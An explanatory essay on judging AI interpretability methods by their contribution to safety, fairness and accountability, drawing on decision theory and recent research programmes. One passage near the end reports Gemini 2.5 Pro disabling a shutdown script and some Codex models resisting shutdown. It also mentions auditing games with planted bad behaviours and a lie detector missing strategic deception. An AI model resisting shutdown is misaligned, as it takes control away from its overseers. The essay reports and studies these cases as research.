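# Measuring interpretability by its contribution to safety, fairness and accountability

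## What explanation methods are and how they are tested

Interpretability research tries to explain why AI models behave as they do. It uses explanation methods, which are techniques for explaining a single output or a whole model in terms a person can understand. These methods are needed largely because neural networks and other models perform calculations too large for anyone to follow, yet hospitals, courts and lenders use them in decisions about people. Researchers have proposed many explanation methods but do not agree on how to judge them. Some look at how much an explanation contributes to a *downstream goal*, a purpose outside interpretability such as safety, fairness or accountability. Others look at properties of the explanation itself, especially its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output.

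*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank's model that turns down a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account. The engineer who built the model has two tools for explaining the refusal. One scores each input by how far it pushed the decision towards yes or no, and might rank the low balance first. The other searches for a similar applicant whom the model would accept, and its output amounts to advice to raise the balance to $14,000.

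The better tool seems to depend on who is asking. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its "principal reasons". A ranked list of inputs looks like a convenient source for these. The applicant may care more about whether a higher salary would get her the loan, which the ranking doesn't show. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs to know how the model treats whole groups, which neither tool can show when run on a single refusal.

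Even after settling on one kind of tool, the engineer can still get conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed a data scientist who had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

### The main families of method

The ranked list is an example of *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its influence on one output. LIME, a widely used tool, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. It presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. SHAP, the best-known alternative, takes the difference between this applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for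 sharing a team's winnings among its players. Other tools, designed for neural networks, calculate how much a tiny change in each input would change the output. Because these methods calculate different quantities, LIME and SHAP numbers for the same input are not directly comparable.

A *counterfactual explanation* tells a person what would have had to be different for a model's decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. Let *f(x)* be the model's score for applicant *x*, and suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least *t*. A refused applicant has *f(x) < t*, and the method looks for an *x′* as close as possible to *x* with *f(x′) ≥ t*. Wachter and colleagues left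 open how to define "close", and suggested that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than the single nearest one, partly because people can change some facts about themselves and not others.

An attribution explains why a model made a decision, while a counterfactual describes what would change it. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of Alice, a mortgage applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could do differently. "Credit score was too low" explains the refusal but doesn't tell her what to do, whereas "increase your income by $10,000" does, provided the bank still uses the same model when she reapplies. Even then, she may read too much into the advice. An applicant with $4,000 in savings who is told that $14,000 would get her the loan would naturally assume that saving more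 would work at least as well, and that being two years older by then wouldn't matter. Günther and colleagues point out that a counterfactual alone doesn't guarantee either assumption.

All of these are *post-hoc explanations*, in which a separate technique explains the model but the model itself stays unreadable. The alternative is an *inherently interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, such as a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use such models from the start, and that explaining black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice. But even a decision tree can be unreadable if it is too large, for example if it has ten thousand branches.

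A newer group of tools, developed for language models, examines what happens inside the model. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which it then uses to produce words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to turn these activations into something people can understand.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of patterns learned from data. Researchers then try to label each entry by looking at the text that activates it. A *steering vector* is usually the difference between the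 average activations for two contrasting behaviours, such as refusing a request and complying with it. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs pushes the output towards one behaviour, so researchers can use it both to test causes and to control the model.

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. The system in *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes a model's activations and a question about them in ordinary English, and returns an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) uses two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

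### Three levels of testing

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced the standard vocabulary for testing explanation methods. They complained that researchers were judging interpretability largely by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the possible tests by how close each comes to real use.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests an explanation with its real users while they do the real task. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, did this with three professional fraud analysts, who decide whether to accept or decline payments to an online retailer. The payments came from the retailer's own records, and the model in use had been unsure about all of them. The analysts first saw only the details of each payment. They then reviewed a new batch with the model's risk score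 added, and finally payments with both the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a tool specific to models built from decision trees. Each analyst reviewed 100 payments with each tool. The researchers showed all three tools' output in the same format, with the six most influential inputs in red or green, so that differences in layout would not affect the comparison.

The researchers already knew which payments were fraudulent, so they could measure accuracy and speed at every stage. Comparing the last two stages isolates the *uplift* from an explanation, which is how much an outcome improves when people have the explanation compared with doing the same task without it. A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), kept that comparison and also counted how often analysts declined or escalated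 a payment. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend using the help people get from explanations written by other people as a baseline, which neither study's comparison provides. Tests like these take a lot of experts' time. Jesus and colleagues had three analysts, whose availability limited how many payments they could review.

A cheaper option is *human-grounded evaluation*, which still uses people but simplifies the task. In a loan version, volunteers with no banking experience might read an applicant's details and an explanation, then predict the model's decision. The test measures only whether they can predict the decision, not whether the decision was good. In other versions, volunteers say what would have to change for the decision to flip, or choose the better of two explanations. Because the experimenter controls the task, this level of evaluation suits general questions, such as which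 explanations people can still follow under severe time pressure. However, someone who can predict every refusal a model will make may still not know which refusals are mistakes.

*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people at all. The researcher picks a formal quantity to stand in for quality, a *proxy*, and calculates it. Counting the rules in a rule list is a simple example, and faithfulness scores also belong here, although Shanklin and colleagues show that two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For a current case, take the score that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use for their written descriptions of activations:

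score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average activation every time scores 0. The score is appealing because a computer can calculate it for millions of activations without human volunteers. But a description can score well without being true or even readable, as long as the second model can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers rely on how they start and constrain the training to keep the text intelligible, and they test separately whether it is informative.

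Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted proxies when experiments with people had already validated the type of explanation, when a method was too immature for such experiments, or when the experiments would be unethical. They asked that the test match the claim. A researcher who says a method helps doctors should test it with doctors, but one who claims only to have found a more accurate short rule list doesn't need to. They also wanted results at each level of testing to inform the others, so that studies of real tasks would show which proxies to trust, and they sketched a large table of tasks against methods as one way to collect this evidence.

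### Why anyone wants explanations

The taxonomy rests on an argument about what explanations are for. Many automated systems, such as postal sorting machines that read addresses and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, run without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that in these cases either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem well enough and used the system for long enough to trust it.

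They trace the need for explanation to *incompleteness*, meaning that the people who build a system cannot write down everything they want from it. A bank can define repayment precisely and train a model to predict it, but it cannot completely define a fair lending decision. Even if it forbids the model to use sex or ethnicity, it can miss a bias that nobody anticipated. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car cannot list every situation in which it might fail, and a clinical system that aims to lower cholesterol may be designed without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation is supposed to let a person notice what the designers left out.

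Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. In their example, an estimate of a missile's position, combined from several sources, may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. Similarly, if a lending model is trained on too few applicants, a statistician can calculate how uncertain its predictions are. Incompleteness would arise if the bank's model used an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity and nobody at the bank had considered the possibility. A margin of error wouldn't account for this problem, and collecting more of the same data would only make the model more confident in the pattern.

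This is a good reason to want explanations but a weaker reason to believe that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one of the ways to reveal such gaps. They also observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished once both had formal definitions, without needing interpretability. Where a definition exists, a bank can check its model's decisions against it directly.

The argument also poses a problem for judging explanations by their results. If explanations matter most where nobody can fully specify the goal, then nobody can fully measure success there either. Experimenters can get around this by testing people on problems whose answers the experimenters know but the participants don't, as Jesus and colleagues did with payments already known to be fraudulent. These tests capture part of a goal, and how much they capture depends on the goal.

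### The three goals as things to measure

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) describes safety as a model performing within expectations once it is in use. For a model that advises people, the obvious measure is how many of its mistakes they catch with an explanation and without one. Accepting the model's advice when it is wrong is called *over-reliance*. Experimenters also have to count the good advice that people reject, because otherwise someone who ignored the model altogether would get a perfect score. In an *auditing game*, researchers deliberately plant a bad behaviour in a language model and see whether an auditor discovers it.

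Fairness here means that a model does not put some groups of people at a disadvantage. The usual measure is a *group gap*, the difference between two groups in some rate. If a bank wrongly refuses 10 in every 100 creditworthy women and 6 in every 100 creditworthy men, the gap in wrongful refusals is four percentage points. An explanation could help someone spot that a model discriminates, or it could lead the model's users to decisions with a smaller gap. Testing these two effects takes separate experiments. The choice of rate matters too, because a bank can close the gap in approvals and still have a gap in wrongful refusals. The choice of groups also matters, and Madsen and colleagues note that any list of protected characteristics is likely to be incomplete.

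Accountability means that when a model fails or harms someone, a person or company has to answer for it. Wachter and colleagues describe three ways an explanation might help the person affected: it could help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. A researcher could test whether refused loan applicants can correctly state the reason, or track whether those who followed the advice later got the loan. *Contestation*, meaning a challenge to a decision before someone who can change it, can be measured most directly, by counting how many people challenge and how many win. These counts are hard to interpret alone, because a bank that makes few mistakes will also lose few challenges. The share of wrong decisions that people overturn is more informative, but calculating it requires knowing independently which decisions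 were wrong.

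## The case for judging explanations by what they achieve

People who would judge explanation methods by outcomes like these often begin by objecting that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton compared their papers and found that the researchers disagreed about what makes a model interpretable and why anyone should want it to be.

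The philosopher Maya Krishnan turned this complaint into an argument against treating interpretability as a goal. Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, that people often want interpretability as a means to other ends, and that they can achieve some of those ends without it. Krishnan concluded that people should discuss the ends directly where possible, to avoid mistaking one possible solution for the problem itself.

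### An unclear word

Lipton found that researchers use "interpretable" in several senses. For some, a model is interpretable if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. Others ask that each part have an intuitive description, as when a branch of a decision tree covers all patients with blood pressure over 150. Others want a proof that the training procedure will settle on a single solution. Post-hoc explanations satisfy none of these, because they only give useful information about a decision after the fact. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since nobody can inspect the workings of a colleague's brain.

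Which models count as interpretable depends on what the word means. Researchers often say that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are more interpretable than neural networks, and this is true of the training procedure. But a linear model with thousands of inputs is too long for anyone to work through, and to match a network's accuracy it often needs heavily processed inputs that mean little to a reader. Even a readable weight can mislead. In a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immune systems.

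Krishnan adds that explaining what caused an output is different from justifying it. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes Krishnan's comparison with asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing about "how their neurons are firing". A bank could trace a loan application through every step of a neural network and still not know whether refusing the loan was reasonable.

All this shows that "this model is interpretable" is an incomplete claim, but the idea may still be repairable. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, agree that scientists have no single notion of interpretation, and they propose one. They distinguish explaining a model from interpreting it, and define interpreting as making an existing explanation easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this distinction rather arbitrary and would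 define interpretability in terms of understanding. Philosophers' disagreement over the definition is no reason to give up on interpretability, just as the several competing definitions of fairness are no reason to give up on fair lending.

Lipton's remedy is more modest than Krishnan's. He asks anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean, and anyone who offers post-hoc explanations to state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. This already means judging post-hoc explanations by their results, although Lipton would let researchers demonstrate transparency directly.

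### A means to other ends

Lipton's survey of motives gives good support to Krishnan's claim that interpretability is a means to something else. Researchers wanted interpretable models so that people could trust them, learn about causes in the world, judge whether a model would work under new conditions, get more information for their own decisions, or check that decisions were fair. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge similarly separates the immediate aim of explaining a model from the ultimate aims the explanation serves.

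Lipton argues that people have these motives for wanting an interpretation because a model's usual scores leave out something they care about, a gap much like Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness. By the same reasoning, if trusting a model just means being confident that it performs well, accurate predictions should be enough for people to trust it.

Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan is too quick to drop interpretability on these grounds. One of their objections is that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is often taken to be among the ultimate goals of science. They concede that this objection has limited force, since scientists want to understand things they find worth studying, such as tumours, and a model that classifies tumours may not be one of them.

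Their other objection, that interpretability may be an all-purpose means like money, is harder to dismiss. People sensibly save money before they know what they will spend it on. Likewise, an engineer who understands a lending model might use that knowledge to fix errors this year and to answer a discrimination complaint the next, so a test on either task alone would undervalue it. But the comparison depends on the explanation being useful for many purposes, as we already know money is, and the way to find that out is to try it on several of them.

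Sometimes the explanation is also part of the goal. If a bank must by law give refused applicants its reasons, it cannot meet that duty by improving its model. Beisbart and Räz suggest that a right to reasons is really a right to a justification, which doesn't require a full account of how the model works. But they think giving the reasons for a decision involves explaining it to some degree.

### Reaching the ends without explanations

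According to Beisbart and Räz, the ends Krishnan has in mind are justifying the use of a model, dealing with bias and discrimination, and combining a model's output with a person's judgement. People can pursue all of these, at least in part, without explanations.

A track record can justify relying on something that nobody involved understands. *Trust in AI* (2022) gives the example of heart patients who check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to trust the device. Bettors likewise trust strong chess players because of their past results, without being able to follow their thinking. The article's title makes the stronger claim that interacting with a black box is necessary and sufficient for trust. The examples only show that it is sometimes sufficient, and they involve devices and people whose future performance should resemble their past performance.

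A bank can look for discrimination by comparing its past decisions and the eventual repayments across groups. Reading the model may add less than one would expect. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that even someone who knows exactly how a model uses its harmless-looking inputs cannot certify that it is fair, because those inputs may be related to protected characteristics in many unknown ways, as a postcode can be to ethnicity. The article concludes that interpretability provides "clarity, not a guarantee" for reliability and trust as well.

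Lipton notes that it matters which cases a model gets wrong, as well as how many. Handing decisions over to a model is not expected to make outcomes worse if it errs only where people also err, but human supervision is worth keeping if the model errs on cases that people find easy. A hospital could check this by comparing the model's past mistakes with its doctors' mistakes.

The approach is weaker when nobody knows what to test for. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer had died. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had protected them.

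A doctor who could read the model would probably notice that something was wrong. An engineer could find the same fault without reading the model, by entering a patient's details once with asthma and once without, but only if they thought to check asthma. Explanations are therefore most clearly needed when they lead people to look into a possible problem nobody had thought of.

Krishnan's conclusion leaves room for such cases, since it applies only "where possible", and Pedeferri quotes Krishnan as saying that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Starting from ends is also compatible with building interpretable models. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, holds that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that models work on new patients or to help clinicians make good decisions with them. The remedies Grote considers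 include relying on a model's proven reliability and building models to be interpretable from the start.

### A weak and a strong version

The view that explanations should be judged by what they achieve comes in two versions. In the weak version, usefulness is evidence of interpretability, because if people do better with an explanation, it probably contained true information about the model in a form they could use. In the strong version, usefulness is all that matters, so researchers who have measured it don't need to measure faithfulness or any other property.

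The weak version is hard to reject, though the evidence can mislead in both directions. Suppose fraud analysts catch more fraud when they see a list of influential inputs. The list may help because it is accurate, or only because it makes them look at each payment for longer. An experimenter can check by showing some analysts a list of random inputs, which would work just as well in the second case. Conversely, an accurate explanation may fail to help because it is badly presented.

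The strong version also assumes that the test captures the whole goal and that its result will hold elsewhere. Krishnan's argument establishes neither assumption. The first is doubtful because people want explanations mostly where they can't fully measure the goal, and a misleading explanation could do well on the part they did measure. Lipton warns of this problem when developers tune explanations to satisfy users. He compares the result to university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" can disguise racial discrimination.

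This leaves a position between the two, in which the outcome decides whether an explanation has succeeded, and other properties help predict whether it will succeed again with a different model or different users. The strong version is most plausible when the explanation is tested on the real task for as long as people use it, because then there is little left to predict.

### Two research programmes

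These questions have become more pressing as interpretability research has grown. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that people in the field were used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal", even as success stories multiplied. Two groups have since proposed ways to judge research on neural networks by its practical results.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls a piece of interpretability research *actionable* if its findings guide actions towards some objective outside interpretability. The paper defines an action as a decision that people would not have made without the finding. An engineer who reads an explanation and does what they had already planned hasn't acted on it in this sense.

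Orgad and colleagues grade research on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a remark that the work "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. *Validation* is how well they have shown that the action works. Some proposals are concrete but untested. They give high scores on both scales to methods for editing what a model has learned without retraining it, and to a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

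The tests depend on the kind of action. If an explanation leads engineers to change a model, the change should beat standard alternatives, carry over to other settings and leave unrelated abilities intact. If it is meant for the model's users, they should perform better at their task, understand the explanation and get consistent explanations for similar cases. If it is meant for regulators, it should make oversight less burdensome than blunt measures such as pausing a model's use.

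Orgad and colleagues also keep faithfulness among their criteria. They test it by altering the parts of a model that an explanation identifies and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. They want researchers to judge interpretability "not only by how well it explains models" but also by what people can do with the result. This position is the weak version of the thesis plus a practical requirement. They also use practical success as a check on accuracy, since a finding that works in the real world is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis.

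In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a narrower programme, giving up its attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely in favour of what it calls a pragmatic approach. Its researchers first choose a final aim, or "North Star", that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. They then choose a *proxy task*, a task on today's models that has a measurable result and stands in for the aim. They check a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the aim.

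The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of patterns. The researchers spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how closely a few dictionary entries could reconstruct the original activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered or how small the error had to be. The team learned more from trying to use the tool. For example, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built from the dictionary entries would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. Attempts to make models forget information with sparse autoencoders also went poorly, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

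The team replaced reconstruction error, a proxy it couldn't connect to any final aim, with proxies it could, such as a classifier's accuracy on new data. These proxies can also fail, and the team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would score very well on a test made up of such cases but miss real strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to serve the aim, and to change the task when they find one.

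The two programmes disagree about which results count. Orgad and colleagues accept any objective outside interpretability, including better performance. In one of their examples, robotics researchers traced a robot's behaviour back to its training demonstrations, removed the harmful ones, and got the best results to date with a third of the data. The DeepMind team would count this result only if it also helped make advanced AI safer. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that some safety researchers go further and see performance gains from interpretability as a risk, because the gains make AI more capable.

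The groups also differ on whether a successful method has to explain anything. Orgad and colleagues assess research meant to analyse or explain a model. The DeepMind team is willing to use a model's internals even if the only aim is to control it, and says its approach is broader than interpretability. In this respect it follows Krishnan's advice, by choosing the goal first and treating explanation as one possible way to reach it.

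### Competing with methods that explain nothing

Both groups accept that if explanations are judged by results, an explanation method has to compete with methods that involve no explanation. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers have been "grading on a curve" by comparing explanation methods only with each other. They want these methods compared with *prompting* (giving a language model better instructions) and *fine-tuning* (training it further on examples of the desired behaviour).

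Suppose a chatbot refuses 70 of every 100 harmful requests. Engineers find a pattern of activations linked to refusal, strengthen it, and raise the figure to 85. But rewriting the chatbot's instructions instead raises it to 90. The discovery about activations may still be true, but it was less useful for this task than rewriting the instructions. Such results are common. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models' behaviour, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods.

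This comparison is stricter than the uplift that Jesus and colleagues measured with their fraud analysts. Uplift doesn't show whether the analysts would have gained more from another use of the same time, such as a second look at each payment.

The DeepMind team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, citing its investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions rather than trying to preserve itself. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time, so they didn't need to examine its activations. The result doesn't extend to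 every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

Simple methods have an advantage when researchers already know what they are looking for. The DeepMind team finds that collecting data to answer a specific question works better than using sparse autoencoders, though it still rates them as powerful tools for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Similarly, the engineer in the asthma example can test for asthma directly if they suspect it, but may otherwise need to read the model.

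Orgad and colleagues think interpretability may have no adequate substitute for checking whether a model is *aligned*, meaning that its goals match people's. They argue that nobody can fully establish this without interpretability, because alignment depends on what the model is trying to achieve and not just on how it behaves. If they are right, Krishnan's claim that other methods can reach the same ends does not hold for this goal. But they offer an argument rather than an experimental result, and the DeepMind team reports that methods which ignore a model's internals have worked surprisingly well.

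### Room for exploration

Neither group wants every study to meet its standard immediately. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work "imperative to drive the field forward", including work that recommends no action. One of their examples is a 2021 study that described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory, in which patterns in the text retrieve stored information. The study scored low on both of their scales and would have failed a strict test of usefulness in 2021, yet it helped inspire later methods for locating and editing knowledge stored in models.

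The DeepMind team concedes less to curiosity-driven research. It encourages researchers to follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then to show that what they found helps with some proxy task. They may choose the task after exploring, and may extend the period once. The team's members disagree about how much purely curiosity-driven research the field needs, and accept that some of the most important insights may come from it. But they think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

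The DeepMind team also describes a group at Anthropic that follows a looser rule. Those researchers explore freely and use measurable tasks mainly to confirm their findings at the end, because they don't find such tasks very helpful earlier. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually successful at this kind of work, but doubts that most researchers would do as well with the looser rule.

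## How the value of an explanation can be calculated

Both programmes tell researchers to test explanations on a concrete task. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this advice is too loose to settle whether a method worked. Suppose auditors try to spot language models trained on toxic text, and a new tool barely improves their accuracy. The tool may be poor, but it may also be that no tool could have helped much with that task, or that the auditors misunderstood how the researchers would score them.

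*Decision theory*, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to separate these possibilities. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026), Guo, Ustun and Hullman use it to calculate how much an explanation could improve people's decisions on a given task, and compare that with how much it actually does.

### The parts of a decision problem

Guo and colleagues' main example is a physician deciding whether to biopsy a patient. The *state* is the fact the physician doesn't know, here whether the patient has the disease. The *actions* are to do the biopsy or not. A *utility function*, u(a, s), scores each combination of an action a and a state s. The *signal* is everything the physician can see before choosing, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction and an explanation of that prediction.

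Suppose that 30% of patients have the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, while leaving the patient alone scores 0.5 either way, so a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above one half. The signal is a scan that comes out either high or low.

The last ingredient is the *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of each pairing of signal and state. It links what the physician sees to what the physician wants to know:

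| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scan | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Low scan | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

So 60% of the patients with a high scan are ill (0.24 ÷ 0.40), and 10% of the rest.

Guo and colleagues measure everything against an ideal reasoner who knows this table, works out the chance of disease from the scan, and always takes the action with the higher expected score. Without the scan, the reasoner has to choose one action for everybody. The best possible score is then

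R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where E stands for the average over all patients. Giving everyone a biopsy scores 0.30 and giving nobody one scores 0.50, so R(∅) is 0.50. With a signal V, the reasoner can choose the best action separately for each value v that the signal takes:

R(V) = Eᵥ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V = v] ]

After a high scan, a biopsy scores 0.60 on average, which beats 0.50. After a low scan, a biopsy would score only 0.10, so the reasoner leaves the patient alone. The best score is therefore 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.54. The difference is the *value of information*:

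Δ = R(V) − R(∅) = 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04

This value depends on the scores as well as the scan. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.7, even a 60% chance of disease wouldn't justify a biopsy. The reasoner would never do one, so the scan would be worth nothing. A signal has value only if it sometimes changes what the decision-maker does, which is close to Orgad and colleagues' definition of an action.

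The calculated value also assumes that people use the explanation ideally. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal in the same way, and warns that people may do worse than this ideal because they misread the signal or give it too much or too little weight.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Now suppose an AI model uses the scan and the patient's other details to predict whether the patient is ill, and a method such as LIME or SHAP explains the prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that the explanation doesn't raise the best possible score, even slightly.

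Call the patient's details x, the prediction ŷ and the explanation z. With the model held fixed, the method computes z from x and ŷ. Anyone who knows x and ŷ and can do any calculation could therefore work out z before seeing it, so seeing it gives them no reason to change their estimate of the chance of disease:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

If the probabilities stay the same, so do the best action and the best score, and R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). The model computes its prediction from x, so the prediction doesn't change the probabilities either for a reasoner who sees everything the model sees, and the best score is R(X).

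In the biopsy example, the explanation might highlight the part of a high scan that most influenced the model. The ideal reasoner keeps its estimate of a 60% chance of disease, does the biopsy and still averages 0.54. Randomness in the method doesn't change this, as long as it is unrelated to who is ill. LIME, for instance, picks its altered copies of a case at random, which can obscure the information in x but not add to it. Guo and colleagues' formal proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about such noisy versions of information, known as *garblings*.

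This kind of explanation can still help despite the result, but only because doctors are not ideal reasoners. Anyone who gives a doctor one assumes that the doctor won't get everything out of the X-ray unaided, and that the explanation will help.

Guo and colleagues describe some ways this could happen. One doctor may have trouble seeing the evidence clearly, and find it easier to connect a short list of influential features to the disease than to read the image itself. Another may judge the evidence well but make inconsistent decisions, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation could help that doctor decide when to trust the model by showing whether it relied on features the doctor also considers important. Someone who knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the disease can't make this comparison, and would need direct information about the state, such as the probability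 that the prediction is correct.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of how a calculation can inform someone who already has all the data. It defines information relative to what an observer can compute. By this measure, computation can create information, whereas in standard information theory, processing data can never add information about anything else. For example, a chest X-ray already determines the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's, but a busy doctor may still learn something from seeing the ratio written down.

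The proof also assumes that the person has all the model's inputs. If the model uses blood tests that don't appear on the doctor's screen, its prediction and explanation can give even an ideal reasoner new information. The doctor may also notice something that isn't in the model's inputs, such as a patient's shortness of breath. In that case R(X), which is calculated from those inputs alone, may set the upper limit too low. Guo and colleagues suggest checking for this by adding the doctor's decisions to the inputs and seeing whether the best score rises.

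### Theoretic, human-complementary and behavioural value

An explanation can at most help someone use x fully, so Guo and colleagues define its *theoretic value* as R(X) − R(∅), which is 0.04 in the biopsy example. This value depends only on the task, so it is the same for LIME, SHAP or any other method. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends calculating it before anything else. If even the ideal reasoner gains little from information about individual patients, researchers will learn little about any explanation from an experiment on that task.

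To compare methods, researchers can split the theoretic value in two. The *independent* part, R(Z) − R(∅), is what the ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone. The *contextual* part, R(X) − R(Z), is what the patient's details would still add. A method with more independent value isn't necessarily more useful in practice. For example, a notice that the model is wrong in a third of cases has no independent value because it is identical for every patient, but it might lead doctors to rely more on things that only they can see.

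The *human-complementary value* takes account of what people already manage by themselves. Researchers first collect people's decisions without the explanation, written Aᴴ. They then calculate the best score an ideal reasoner could reach from those decisions alone, and subtract it from the ceiling:

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(Aᴴ)

Suppose doctors in the example score 0.510 unaided. That is above 0.50, so more than half of the patients they biopsy must be ill, and the numbers also imply that fewer than half of those they don't biopsy are ill. An ideal reasoner who saw only the doctors' choices could do no better than copy them, so R(Aᴴ) is also 0.510, and the human-complementary value is 0.030.

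The human-complementary value measures information missing from people's decisions, which is not always the same as their room for improvement. A confused doctor who biopsies exactly the patients with low scans would score 0.26. A reasoner who noticed the pattern could reverse every choice and score 0.54. The human-complementary value would be zero, although the doctor has a great deal to gain.

The *behavioural value* of an explanation is how much it raises real people's average score, ideally measured in an experiment that assigns explanations at random. If the doctors score 0.510 without an explanation and 0.525 with it, its behavioural value is 0.525 − 0.510 = 0.015.

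The explanation gave the doctors a gain of 0.015, which was half of what was left, because the attainable total was only 0.04 and they had already captured 0.01 of it. The same 0.015 would be disappointing on a task with 0.30 to gain.

The behavioural value is negative if people do worse with the explanation. It can also exceed the theoretic value. If doctors ordered far too many biopsies and scored 0.42, an explanation that brought them to 0.50 would have a behavioural value of 0.08, twice the attainable total. But they could have scored 0.50 without the scan or the explanation, by knowing how rare the disease is and never doing a biopsy. Guo and colleagues regard such results as a sign of a badly designed task.

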